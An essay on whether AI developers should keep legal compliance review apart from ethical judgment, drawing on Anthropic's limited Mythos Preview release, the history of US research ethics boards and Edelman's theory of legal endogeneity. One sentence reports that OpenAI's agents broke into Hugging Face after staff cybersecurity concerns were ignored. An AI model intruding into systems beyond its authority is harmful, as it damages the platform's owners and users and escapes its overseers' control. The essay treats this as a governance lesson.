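# Keeping legal compliance review separate from ethical judgment at AI developers

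## The two kinds of review and the question of combining them

AI developers review a model before release for two purposes. Compliance review means checking whether an activity meets the rules that bind the company, and keeping the records that prove it. These rules may come from legislation or the company's own policies. Ethical judgment means deciding whether the activity is acceptable on its merits, including where no rule applies. A company can give both jobs to the same people or keep them separate, and people disagree about which works better.

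The choice is fairly new for AI developers, because for years they had few rules to comply with. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (the most capable models at any given time) to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models. The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. All of this takes staff time, much of it probably from the people who best understand the models' risks. A company would also want those people thinking about dangers that no law covers yet.

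### One release, two questions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), was the model's skill in cybersecurity. Without human help, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill can help both defenders who repair software and attackers who break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access only to some organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

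Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for handling severe risks, allowed a general release. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision against one did not stem from the policy's requirements, and its overall conclusion under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. It cited no legal bar either, but still decided that a general release was not acceptable. This is the company's own account, and a limited release can also have commercial attractions, so the case is weak evidence about motives. It is, however, good evidence that the questions of whether a release is allowed and whether it is acceptable can have different answers.

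Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* contrasted two readings. On the first, the policy had failed because it did not hold back a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to sell widely. On the second, Anthropic was worried about a specific threat rather than the runaway general intelligence that the policy mainly addresses. On both readings, the rules Anthropic had written in advance did not settle the matter, so somebody still had to decide it.

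Anthropic also defines "catastrophic risk" differently for different purposes. In its voluntary policy, the term means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its regulatory definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of financial damage. A bad enough cyberattack on a hospital network could meet the regulatory definition but fall far short of the voluntary one. Writing that a model poses little catastrophic risk is therefore a much stronger claim in a compliance file than under the voluntary policy.

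The same release also drew a procedural complaint. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy for publishing an analysis of the model's risks. Procedural review covers whether people took the steps they had promised to take, while substantive review covers whether their conclusion was right. Anthropic could have missed the deadline and still been right to hold the model back, or met the deadline and been wrong to hold it back.

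### Measuring harm and accepting it

Safety review is easy to confuse with both legal compliance review and ethical judgment. It means estimating what harm a model could do and whether the safeguards are enough, and a company can do it whether or not a law requires it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows established international standards in separating two steps that people often conflate. In risk analysis, staff gather information and work out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In risk evaluation, they compare the result with criteria set beforehand and decide whether the risk is acceptable or needs reducing.

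Suppose testers estimate that a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a particular disaster. Two people can accept that estimate and still disagree about the release, because one thinks the benefits to medicine outweigh the risk and the other thinks no private company may impose such a risk on strangers. More testing will not settle their disagreement. Safety review produces the estimate, but deciding how much risk to tolerate, and on whose behalf, requires ethical judgment, both when the company sets its criteria and when it applies them to a model.

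Companies have not always set the criteria clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the assessors called vague and discretionary. They asked for a stated maximum, ideally in probabilities and amounts of damage. They also pointed out that a company without a written tolerance still has an unwritten one. Such a company makes an unrecorded ethical judgment at release, as part of what looks like a technical sign-off.

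Ethical judgment also has to cover more than harm. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* draws on a distinction between hard impacts, such as pollution or physical injury, which assessors can observe and count, and soft impacts, such as changes in people's values, habits and social practices. Assessors who look only for measurable damage easily miss the soft impacts. A safety review could do its own job very well and still not help determine whether a companion chatbot is changing what its users expect of friendship.

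The legal function is also distinct. The company's lawyers advise and defend the company, and although their work overlaps with compliance review, their duty is to the company as their client. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such a warning concerns danger to the company, which often coincides with danger to the public, but it would be unlikely to reflect a harm for which nobody can sue.

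### Three degrees of separation

"Separate" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Keeping separate documents is the mildest form of separation. Anthropic has a compliance framework, which is the document a developer publishes to meet a frontier AI law. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic explained that it would keep its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the rules or differs from them. In the policy, Anthropic also commits to addressing any further legal requirements in other documents. Largely the same work supports both documents. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one set of risk tests under the headings of both the policy and the framework. Separate documents keep the voluntary standard from shrinking to the legal one on paper,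 but they do not change who does the thinking.

Separate staff and reporting lines go further. The people who check compliance answer to one executive, often the head of the legal department, and the people who judge acceptability answer to someone else, perhaps directly to the board. That way, the manager responsible for getting the company safely past a regulator does not also set the pay and priorities of those who ask whether the regulator's standard is good enough. The agreement that the six developers signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a limited form of this separation. Duball describes an independent board-level committee that reviews internal progress reports on the company's controls. But progress on agreed controls is mostly a compliance matter, so such a committee could be fully independent of management and never discuss ethics.

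When legal compliance and ethics are decided separately, a release needs both approvals, and a strong result in one review cannot make up for failing the other. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a similar rule for judging uses of AI: first exclude every use that fails a minimum standard of rights, then compare the rest on performance and other criteria, so that a high score cannot offset a failure on rights. The paper is conceptual and has no data on whether organisations that follow such a rule make better decisions.

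A company does not have to adopt these arrangements in order. It could publish two documents and have one vice-president sign both. It could also use a single form with two signatories, which would separate the reviews more than the two documents do if either signatory can really refuse.

Requiring two decisions creates a risk that each reviewer will assume the other will deal with the hard part. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, cite an example from British medicine. The legal scholar Miola found situations in which the law left a decision to professional medical ethics, which then referred it back to the law, so nobody decided. Any scheme with two approvals has to state who is responsible for a question that both reviewers would rather avoid.

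### From norm to policy to law

Much of the law that compliance staff now check began as someone's ethical judgment. A professional norm is a standard that members of an occupation hold each other to without legal force. It becomes institutional policy when an organisation writes it down and has its staff apply it to everyone the policy covers. It becomes law when a legislature or court makes it legally binding, as happened with ethics board review of medical research on human subjects.

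Courts can give a profession's norms legal force without a statute. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the doctor's actions as proper practice, even if the judge would have chosen differently. Delacroix and Wagner discuss critics who regard this as the law abdicating its responsibility. The test's scope has since narrowed, notably over what doctors must tell patients about risks.

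In frontier AI the sequence was quicker, and professional bodies played little part. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, 11 other companies followed with similar frameworks, and these then served as a foundation for regulation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. No equivalent of a medical council was involved. Delacroix and Wagner point out that the codes of the main computing societies lack meaningful consequences, such as expulsion, for members who break them. The standards therefore passed to legislators from companies, each of which had written its own.

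Each step changes who can enforce the standard and who can alter it. A colleague can disapprove, a manager can discipline, and a state can fine. A profession can revise a norm as its members learn, and a company can rewrite a policy within weeks, but a legislature may take years to change a law. In Anthropic's view, the benefit of SB 53 is that developers can no longer quietly abandon their commitments when competition intensifies. The drawback, if there is one, is that staff who used to ask what the standard was for may start asking only whether they have met it.

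### Three positions

That worry, that compliance crowds out judgment, is the main argument for separation. Its philosophical basis is not very controversial. Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, compares regulation to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal. A player can know all the rules without knowing which moves are good. He uses "soft ethics" for the question of what an organisation ought to do beyond existing regulation, and "hard ethics" for the moral arguments that shape or challenge the law. Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, are harsher, objecting that treating ethics as compliance is inflexible, because it excludes new problems as they arise; narrow, because it equates ethics with conformity to an authority's standards; impractical, because algorithms will make mistakes on new data; and harmful,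 because it keeps dissenting values from emerging. Their paper is a white paper for a start-up with a rival product to sell, and it does not test these claims.

The distinction between the two questions does not by itself justify separate offices, because one person can be good at answering both, just as a doctor can be good at both treating patients and keeping records. Floridi himself writes that hard and soft ethics are often inextricable in practice. Advocates of separation need evidence that staff who do both jobs give less attention to risks outside the rules than they otherwise would, and that splitting the jobs restores that attention.

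The opposite view is that ethical review gets ignored without legal force, so it should be part of the compliance process, where a refusal has consequences. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares cases to examine how formal ethics governance can lose its influence over operations under competitive pressure while remaining officially visible. Its cases involve internal dissent and reduced safety oversight, so they are more useful for learning how this happens than how often.

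The case for combining the two reviews also needs more evidence. Executives who overrode a warning might have overridden it even if it had come from a compliance department. Stronger evidence would be cases where a legal duty gave an ethical objection enough weight to change a decision. Combining the reviews could also exclude some ethical objections. If staff can invoke the compliance process only for harms that a statute lists, it will protect the objections that the law already supported and drop the others.

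A third group thinks the internal arrangements are a distraction and would put the effort into better law. Delacroix and Wagner argue that the real purpose of many corporate ethics boards is political, to prevent or limit regulation. However, they do not want law to replace ethics, and would have professional bodies develop standards alongside the law. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes a firmer line. Duball quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce the harms is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The September agreement strengthens his case, since President Trump called it "morally binding" and nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

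The difficulty for this position is that legislatures are too slow. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced its decision on general release on 7 April, six weeks later. No legislature works at that speed, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has dismissed an earlier congressional report on AI as obsolete because the technology had moved on. A law could instead let a regulator decide case by case. Its supporters would need to show that the regulator could get the facts in time and had the expertise to weigh them. The regulator would also face the same choice about whether one office should judge both what is lawful and what is acceptable.

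## How research ethics boards became compliance offices

In American medical research, institutional review boards have handled both ethical judgment and legal compliance for fifty years. These committees, usually at universities or hospitals, review research on human subjects before it starts. Their members judge whether a study's risks are acceptable and make sure it meets federal regulations. In *Regulating Human Research* (2020), the sociologist Sarah Babb traces how the boards changed from committees of academic volunteers into what she calls compliance bureaucracies, which are non-governmental offices whose skilled staff interpret, apply and oversee government rules.

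### From peer pressure to federal law

According to the sociologist Carol Heimer (2006), in *Responsibility in Health Care*, medical researchers once enforced ethical principles mainly through informal pressure on each other, while sponsors exercised somewhat more formal control. Written codes existed, including the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi medical experiments, and the World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki. But a researcher who ignored them risked little more than the disapproval of colleagues and perhaps the loss of a sponsor.

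Professional norms did not stop the Tuskegee syphilis study, even though nobody needed a theory of ethics to see what was wrong with it. For decades, federally funded researchers observed African American men, most of them poor and illiterate, to see what untreated syphilis did to them. They told the men that they were treating them for "bad blood". When penicillin turned out to cure the disease, the researchers did not offer it. By the time journalists broke the story in 1972, up to 28 men had died from lack of treatment, according to Leary's *Behind Closed Doors, Part 1*.

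Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on 12 July 1974. The Act authorised regulations requiring a board to review federally funded research on human subjects. It also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to work out the ethical principles that such research should follow, which the commission set out in *The Belmont Report* (1979). Under these principles, researchers should keep risks low and in proportion to the likely benefits, make sure that subjects understand the research and take part voluntarily, and select subjects fairly.

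The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* records that regulations on human subjects were in place by 30 May 1974, almost five years before the commission published its report, so the law did not simply write down principles that the profession had already agreed on. In 1991 a group of federal agencies adopted a shared version of the regulations, known as the Common Rule.

Heimer uses the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's term "double institutionalization" for what happens when the legal system begins to back a rule that another part of society made and enforced. She adds that people in health care are often confused about which rules have that backing, and mistake guidelines for law. Doctors who make this mistake are likely to treat a guideline as settled when they could argue with it.

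### The volunteer boards

Congress left the reviewing to the research institutions. According to *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007), legislators wanted to leave room for local methods and avoid creating a central bureaucracy. Universities filled the boards with faculty members, typically under an unpaid chair with one clerical assistant. Two biomedical researchers from Tufts University told a conference in 1980 that the chair's job was to keep up with the regulations and teach them to the other members.

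Babb calls the years up to the late 1990s the "era of approximate compliance". The volunteers took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. The appeal of this arrangement was that people who understood the research discussed whether it was right and spent little time on forms. But they were also colleagues of the people they reviewed and had other full-time jobs, and biomedical research was becoming larger, more complex and more commercial.

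In June 1998 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services criticised the whole system. *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a forum post that corrects the dates in a popular account of these events, quotes a later summary of the findings, according to which the volume of studies and "pervasive conflicts of interest" had seriously strained the boards' ability to protect subjects. So the volunteers had trouble protecting subjects as well as handling paperwork.

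### The crackdown of 1998 to 2002

The same post lists the main actions federal regulators then took to shut down research. In March 1999 the Office for Protection from Research Risks, then the responsible agency, suspended more than 1,000 studies at veterans' hospitals over violations of informed consent. In May it stopped all human research at Duke University Medical Center for four days. By 2000, regulators had halted research at eight institutions. A new agency, the Office for Human Research Protections, took over that June. In July 2001 it suspended all federally funded research on human subjects at Johns Hopkins University after Ellen Roche, a participant in an asthma study there, died.

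A suspension could cost a university or hospital millions of dollars. In Babb's account, regulators punished institutions for non-compliance without fully defining compliance, so institutions adopted the most conservative reading of the regulations and hired specialists to apply it. She calls this the "era of hypercompliance".

As a result, many more sociologists, anthropologists and other scholars had to submit their work for review, including unfunded projects and projects that the regulations exempted. Their institutions required this because they had reinterpreted the existing rules, not because of any new one. A scholar might hear that federal law required a review when the requirement actually came from her own university's caution, which is the confusion that Heimer describes. Later, a movement among the administrators themselves brought some relief by promoting a more flexible approach.

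### What the staff took over

Babb interviewed more than fifty people in and around the boards. Most were current or former administrators, and the rest included former regulators, consultants and faculty members. She found that from about the mid-2000s, many decisions moved from the faculty to full-time staff because reviews needed to be faster and cheaper.

| Task | Volunteer board | Compliance office |
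|---|---|---|
| Knowing the regulations | Faculty chair, who teaches the members | Professional staff |
| Deciding whether a study is exempt | Faculty volunteers | Staff |
| Telling researchers what to change before the board meets | Faculty volunteers | Staff |
| Approving studies that qualify for a faster, "expedited" review | Faculty volunteers | Experienced staff who are board members can approve them |
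| Approving the riskiest studies | Faculty volunteers | Full board, with a faculty majority and some voting staff |

Babb's own project went through the new system. Staff members, with no faculty involved, decided it was exempt, and she based her consent form on a template they had designed.

The offices grew quickly. In a 2007 survey, more than half of respondents said their office had at least three full-time staff, and some reported nine or more. Another survey published that year found that the median annual cost of running a board at an academic medical centre was $781,224, with salaries the largest part. Many of the new staff had advanced degrees, and they answered to senior administrators rather than to a faculty chair.

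The faculty majority on the board still debates the hard cases, and may do it better now that someone else handles the regulations. But most studies no longer reach a meeting, and staff have already changed the ones that do. If a study raises a problem that fits none of the regulatory categories, the board will discuss it only if an administrator notices it and thinks it is worth passing on. Babb's interviews were mostly with administrators, so they are better evidence of how work moved from faculty to staff than of whether research subjects became safer.

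### Why a small federal office produced large private ones

When Babb visited the Office for Human Research Protections, its 22 employees were responsible for more than 10,000 boards, or over 450 each. The office usually audited a board only when it learned of a problem. It could issue guidance but had no authority to set formal precedents.

This weakness helps explain the size of the private offices. Institutions hired staff as a form of insurance, because an audit was unlikely but could lead to a very large loss, and nobody in government could tell them exactly what would be enough to pass. Babb describes the boards as part of the "workaround state", her term for the US government's practice of leaving to private bodies work that other rich democracies do centrally. In France and the United Kingdom, for example, researchers who want to run a clinical trial typically apply through a national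 system, which assigns them a committee.

Edward Dove, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, doubts the story is so distinctively American. Canada also has local boards, and in his experience full-time staff largely run them. In his own research on the British National Health Service's committees, he found that professional staff were crucial but the members clearly played the central role. Although he did not study how the British committees had changed over time, the comparison suggests that trained staff do not have to displace the people who make the ethical judgments, and that a lot depends on what the staff have to prove and to whom.

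In the United States, research ethics boards have to prove that they followed procedure. The National Research Act gives individuals no right to sue, and lawsuits over the boards' decisions are rare, so audits largely determine what counts as compliance. Since auditors cannot set ethical precedents, they mainly check whether a properly constituted committee considered the required criteria and followed its own policies. The institution must be able to document this for every decision. A board that debated a difficult trial for two hours but kept poor minutes could fail an audit that it would have passed by approving the trial in five minutes with perfect records. Audits therefore give institutions little reason to pay for better substantive review.

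Courts have more influence in employment discrimination law than in research ethics, and Babb finds that in employment cases they reward recognisable gestures of good faith. The theory of legal endogeneity, which came from that field, is that regulated organisations help shape what counts as obeying the law.

The demand for records also affects how researchers learn about ethics, since online courses give the institution an audit trail. *Outsourcing Ethics*, the historian Zachary Schrag's review of Babb's book for the American Association of University Professors, describes online courses that warn researchers against atrocities like those of the Nazi doctors but do not explore the current debates in their own disciplines.

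Some institutions pay an outside board instead. In 2018 the largest for-profit board charged $1,864 per study, plus $1,076 for each principal investigator and further fees for changes. According to Dove, for-profit boards now review most privately sponsored biomedical research, and many lack adequate transparency and accountability.

### A question that the law took away

Auditors give boards a reason to neglect some questions, but the Common Rule excludes one outright. Under section 46.111, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But it should not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

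Suppose psychologists want to test which messages best persuade people not to vote. Reading the messages poses almost no risk to the volunteers. The board may count the importance of the findings in the study's favour, but it should not weigh the harm a political campaign could do with them.

The exclusion is defensible. Without it, board members could block a study because they disliked the policies its results might support, and a committee with expertise in consent forms may be a poor judge of distant social effects. But the exclusion does not make anyone else responsible for considering those effects. When one office handles both legal compliance and ethical review, the institution easily ends up considering only what the law allows its reviewers to consider. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review later tried to fill this gap.

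Boards have behaved differently where the law is merely silent. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the government's advisory committee on human research protections, SACHRP, examined risks to people who are not research subjects, such as the sexual partner of someone testing a new contraceptive or the family of a volunteer in a vaccine trial. The committee found that boards regularly consider these risks because they regard doing so as part of their ethical responsibility, although the regulations barely mention such people and some argue that boards therefore need not consider them. It recommended that boards continue, but look only at risks that are more than minimal and rely on other experts, such as infection control staff, where an institution has them.

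This is evidence against the idea that a compliance office will ignore whatever the rules leave out. The evidence is limited because SACHRP gives examples but does not measure how often boards consider outsiders or change a study to protect them. SACHRP also acknowledges that research on data that cannot identify anyone may fall outside board review, even though the published findings could harm a whole community. The committee leaves researchers, sponsors, institutions and journal editors to deal with that harm, without making any one of them responsible.

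### Official ethics and ethics on the ground

Heimer studied what happens after a board has approved a study. *'Wicked' ethics* (Heimer 2013) compares "official ethics", the dilemmas that bioethicists and compliance staff recognise, with "ethics on the ground", the problems that clinic staff meet at work. Heimer and her team observed five HIV clinics between 2003 and 2007, two in the United States and one each in South Africa, Uganda and Thailand. *Governing the Global Clinic*, her 2025 book on the project, reports nearly two years of fieldwork in one American clinic, thirteen months in the other, and well over a hundred formal interviews. All five clinics received American research money, which brought them under American rules.

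She found that official attempts at universal solutions often made ethical problems harder to solve. She compares these ethical problems to "wicked problems", a planning theory term for problems that have no agreed definition and that change as people try to solve them. Ethics on the ground was partly the staff's response to this difficulty.

*A home-based rehabilitation intervention for people living with HIV and disability* describes a South African trial that drew on her distinction. The researchers had ethical approval and a signed consent form from each participant, but they decided that this was not enough. Health workers would be visiting participants at home, which could make neighbours suspicious, and people in South Africa had been attacked and killed after revealing that they had HIV. Consent forms could not protect participants from this danger, so the researchers gave the workers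 extra ethical training and asked them to tell curious neighbours that the trial was about home exercise for people in the community.

Sociologists who study the boards, including Heimer, argue more generally that ethics is harder to regulate than science because what is right depends on the context and on standards that people work out among themselves. Boards therefore often substitute bureaucratic ethics for professional ethics. Researchers now have to fill in a form correctly, where they once had to satisfy their own and their colleagues' sense of what was decent.

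The same clinics also provide some of the best evidence against a simple story of decline. In *Performing Regulation* (2012), Heimer and Gazley watched inspections, many by monitors who checked trial records for sponsors. They expected ritual and saw some, as staff cleaned the rooms, threw out expired medicines and checked in advance the files they thought the monitor would request. One research coordinator in Uganda estimated she spent a month preparing for a single visit.

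But the performance often turned into cooperation. Once monitors believed that a clinic was acting in good faith, they discussed awkward rules with the staff, exchanged advice and agreed on what to report. Staff let the monitors see how the clinic really worked, so the monitors could judge whether it was meeting the purpose of the rules. This happened less often outside the United States, where cultural differences and a lack of resources made it harder for staff to win the monitors' trust.

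Heimer and Gazley also noticed that one American research nurse described research procedures as "what they want" but said "you have to" when talking about ordinary nursing tasks such as drawing blood. Through training, she had come to accept the nursing rules as her own. The sociologists argue that people are most likely to follow a rule as empty ritual when they still see it as somebody else's. If they are right, a rule's legal status matters less than whether the people who apply it understand its purpose and accept it as part of their work.

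Even dull paperwork can reveal serious wrongdoing. In 2008 and 2009 a monitor noticed odd signatures on consent forms and other documents at a Chicago HIV specialist's practice. An investigation found that medical examinations had been falsified and more than two hundred tablets of trial drugs were missing. A research coordinator had been embezzling the subjects' payments.

### Did the boards get worse?

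Babb does not think the volunteers should have been left in charge. Trained staff could understand rules that busy academics could not, and could control the cost of compliance. She sees the advantages of a more centralized system like Britain's, but considers the American one much better than nothing. Because private offices run it, it also offers some protection that hostile politicians cannot easily remove.

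Schrag is less impressed. He reads Babb as taking the apparent absence of biomedical scandals in recent decades as a sign that the system protects people, and replies that "scandal is a matter of opinion". Research participants have continued to die. In one case, the board supervising trials at a dirty, overcrowded facility belonged to the spouse of one of the facility's executives. Neither has a count of harms before and after the change, so their disagreement about safety remains open.

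Schrag's other complaint bears more directly on combining the two jobs. Administrators freely told Babb that they felt a duty to help their institutions avoid bad headlines. That aim differs from protecting subjects, and it can work against harmless research that offends someone powerful. In the 1990s, Babb travelled to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name on their government's policies. She doubts that a graduate student could do the same today.

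Other critics think the boards have too few rules. The law professor Carl Schneider, in an interview that Blattman quotes, objects that they answer to nobody and have "little more than empty principles" to guide them. His complaint and Schrag's can both be true. A board may be strict about the format of a consent form but arbitrary about whether a study is acceptable, because auditors check only the format. The sociologist Laura Stark takes a milder view in *Victims in Our Own Minds*. She points out that researchers might one day study her too, and as a potential subject she sees some merit in ethics review, including for social scientists.

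The most detailed defence is *Research Ethics From the Inside*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the former chair of a private consulting firm's ethics board. The firm set up the board in 1994 because a federal funder required one for a small project. Its members were six employees and an outside ethicist. They expected the firm to dissolve the board after one review, but managers kept it in case other clients wanted one. The members then pushed for the board to cover more of the firm's research, and the firm eventually committed to reviewing all of its research on human subjects, including work without federal funding. In this case, a legal requirement created a place for ethical judgment that the firm had not had before.

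That board had real power, because the company could not begin work with human subjects, or be paid for it, until the board approved. The board also considered harm to people outside the study. In one case, a law firm hired the company to study the health effects of industrial waste in a town's water, on behalf of the manufacturer that had dumped it. The board concluded that the study's design would greatly understate the harm. Answering the questions was unlikely to hurt the participants, but flawed results could deprive them and their neighbours of fair compensation and set a precedent for similar cases elsewhere. Such a precedent is close to the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes. When the board tried to strengthen the design, the client cancelled the contract. The chair suspects that the client found another contractor.

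This is one chair's account of his or her own board, so it is likely to be flattering. But it shows that employees can apply a legal rule and still object to something the rule does not cover, even when objecting hurts their employer. The chair also admits that companies pressure their boards to approve profitable work, especially in bad economic times.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble universities in the late 1990s in some ways. They review their own work, and new laws are turning their voluntary practices into duties. The six that signed the White House agreement are due to hire outside auditors before the standards for their controls are settled. If the penalties are heavy and the standards vague, the history of the boards suggests that developers will interpret whatever an auditor can check as cautiously as possible, and hire people to document their compliance.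 The risk to ethical judgment will be greater if auditors check only whether a company followed its own procedures.

The definition of a research subject is also too narrow for much of what AI developers do. Culture Digitally's *When Science, Customer Service, and Human Subjects Research Collide. Now What?* (2014) argued that people who study online behaviour, whether inside or outside companies, were already doing human subjects research. But the largest risks from a frontier model fall on people who never used it or took part in a test, so informed consent cannot protect them. The Common Rule sets aside the long-range effects of applying what research produces, yet those effects are most of what an AI developer's ethical review needs to consider.

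AI developers lack other features of these boards. A board can stop a study before it starts, but SB 53 does not require developers to get a committee's permission before releasing a model. Most members of university boards are still faculty, whose careers do not depend on any one study going ahead. An AI developer's reviewers are mostly its own employees, and a release may affect the value of their shares. Developers also have no counterpart to the Belmont Report, a public statement of principles that a reviewer can cite against an employer.

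AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing only a few frontier developers, so they could get to know each company well enough for the kind of cooperation that Heimer and Gazley saw in the clinics. That would take inspectors who understand the models and whom staff trust enough to show unfinished work. Auditors whom the developers choose and pay are in a weaker position, closer to that of the for-profit boards. A developer that dislikes one auditor's questions may be able to find another, as the consulting firm's client apparently found another contractor.

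## How companies come to decide what compliance means

American universities built their ethics review offices around what a federal auditor could check. American employers did something similar with civil rights law, and judges later accepted the employers' idea of what the law required. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity to explain how this happens. In her account, companies decide what counts as obeying a law long before most questions reach a court. If she is right, the staff who do compliance review also decide much of what compliance means, so it matters whether they consider the law's purpose.

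### From a statute to a grievance procedure

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits workplace discrimination based on race, sex and some other characteristics. It does not define discrimination or explain how employers should avoid it, so others have to work this out. *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (Edelman, 2004) describes six stages by which an answer develops.

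Executives generally learn about a new law from lawyers, consultants and personnel staff rather than by reading it. These advisers tell them how dangerous the law is and what to do about it. They often exaggerate the danger, partly because they see protecting the company as their job and partly because they are selling the remedy. The remedy is usually something visible, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance procedure or an equal opportunity office. It spreads as professionals meet at conferences and companies copy each other.

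In the third stage, staff apply the new procedures and so decide what the law means from day to day. A woman who believes she missed a promotion because of her sex takes her complaint to a company employee, and in-house lawyers may then run a trial-like process with few of a court's protections. Over time, employees and managers come to see the procedure as the law, and someone who loses there may never sue. If she does, the lawyers on both sides argue largely about the procedure. In the last stage, the judge treats the procedure's existence as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, which gives other employers a good reason to adopt the same procedure.

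This can happen without bad faith, simply because staff translate the law into terms that suit a business. *Privacy Law’s False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) recounts an example from Edelman's research, in which compliance staff came to describe their work as promoting "diversity". They justified diversity as good for profits, and used the term to cover differences in dress and communication style as well as race and sex. A manager could sincerely support diversity in this sense and lose sight of the discrimination that Congress had passed the law to stop.

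The Supreme Court encouraged employers to rely on procedures. In 1986 it suggested that a good enough grievance procedure might help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In 1998 it made this a formal defence. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. A court applying this test properly has to assess whether the procedure was adequate.

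### What judges did with the policies

Many judges did not ask whether a company's compliance structures were adequate. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to find out who won. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. A judge counted as deferring to one of these structures only if the judge used it as evidence of non-discrimination without any real examination of whether it was adequate. Even minimal analysis kept an opinion out of the count, so the figures probably understate the problem.

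Courts have sometimes deferred to employers to a startling degree. In a 1984 case, an appeal court accepted an employer's explanation that it had dismissed a man as part of a "reduction in force", although he was the only person to lose his job. The court also held it against him that he had not used the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In a 2000 case, the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

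Other judges looked more closely at how employers used their procedures. An electricity company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against nepotism, since her husband also worked there. The court found that the company had often not applied the rule to men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her. Such substantive review didn't always favour the employee. When a teacher claimed that his school district had forced him out because of his age, the court examined the disciplinary process step by step and found that the district had followed it properly.

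Judges deferred more often over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, they deferred in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. In the appeal courts, Edelman and colleagues found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s the rate was almost 30 per cent. They found that deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions.

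Employees won at least part of their case in 43 per cent of the opinions. After controls for the type of case, the court, the year and the people involved, each additional structure that a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of an employee victory. That would reduce a 43 per cent chance of winning something to about 20 per cent. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate, so employers seem to have gained almost as much from structures that judges had not examined.

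The opinions cannot show whether deference to an employer's policies led judges to decide for the employer, or whether judges who had already decided might have mentioned the policies to make their reasoning look more thorough. Krieger and her co-authors doubt that the second explanation accounts for the whole link between deference and rulings for employers. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it also held in 450 opinions on a kind of motion where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. They think that because sensible employers have policies, judges assume an employer with policies is probably sensible and would not discriminate. They also cite experiments by Kaiser and colleagues, in which white and male participants read about imaginary companies and judged those with diversity programmes to be fairer, even when the facts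 showed that women or minorities had done badly there.

But the study did not control for the strength of the employee's evidence. An employee with a weak case may have had nothing to say against the policy, leaving the judge little to examine. The study is strong evidence that untested policies became a normal part of judicial reasoning, but weaker evidence that they decided cases.

### When a policy is more than a symbol

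An untested policy could still be a good one, and Edelman's theory allows for some compliance measures to be effective. She thought law could also produce significant change indirectly, by altering what managers regard as good management. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of her later book, includes among its questions for future research the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

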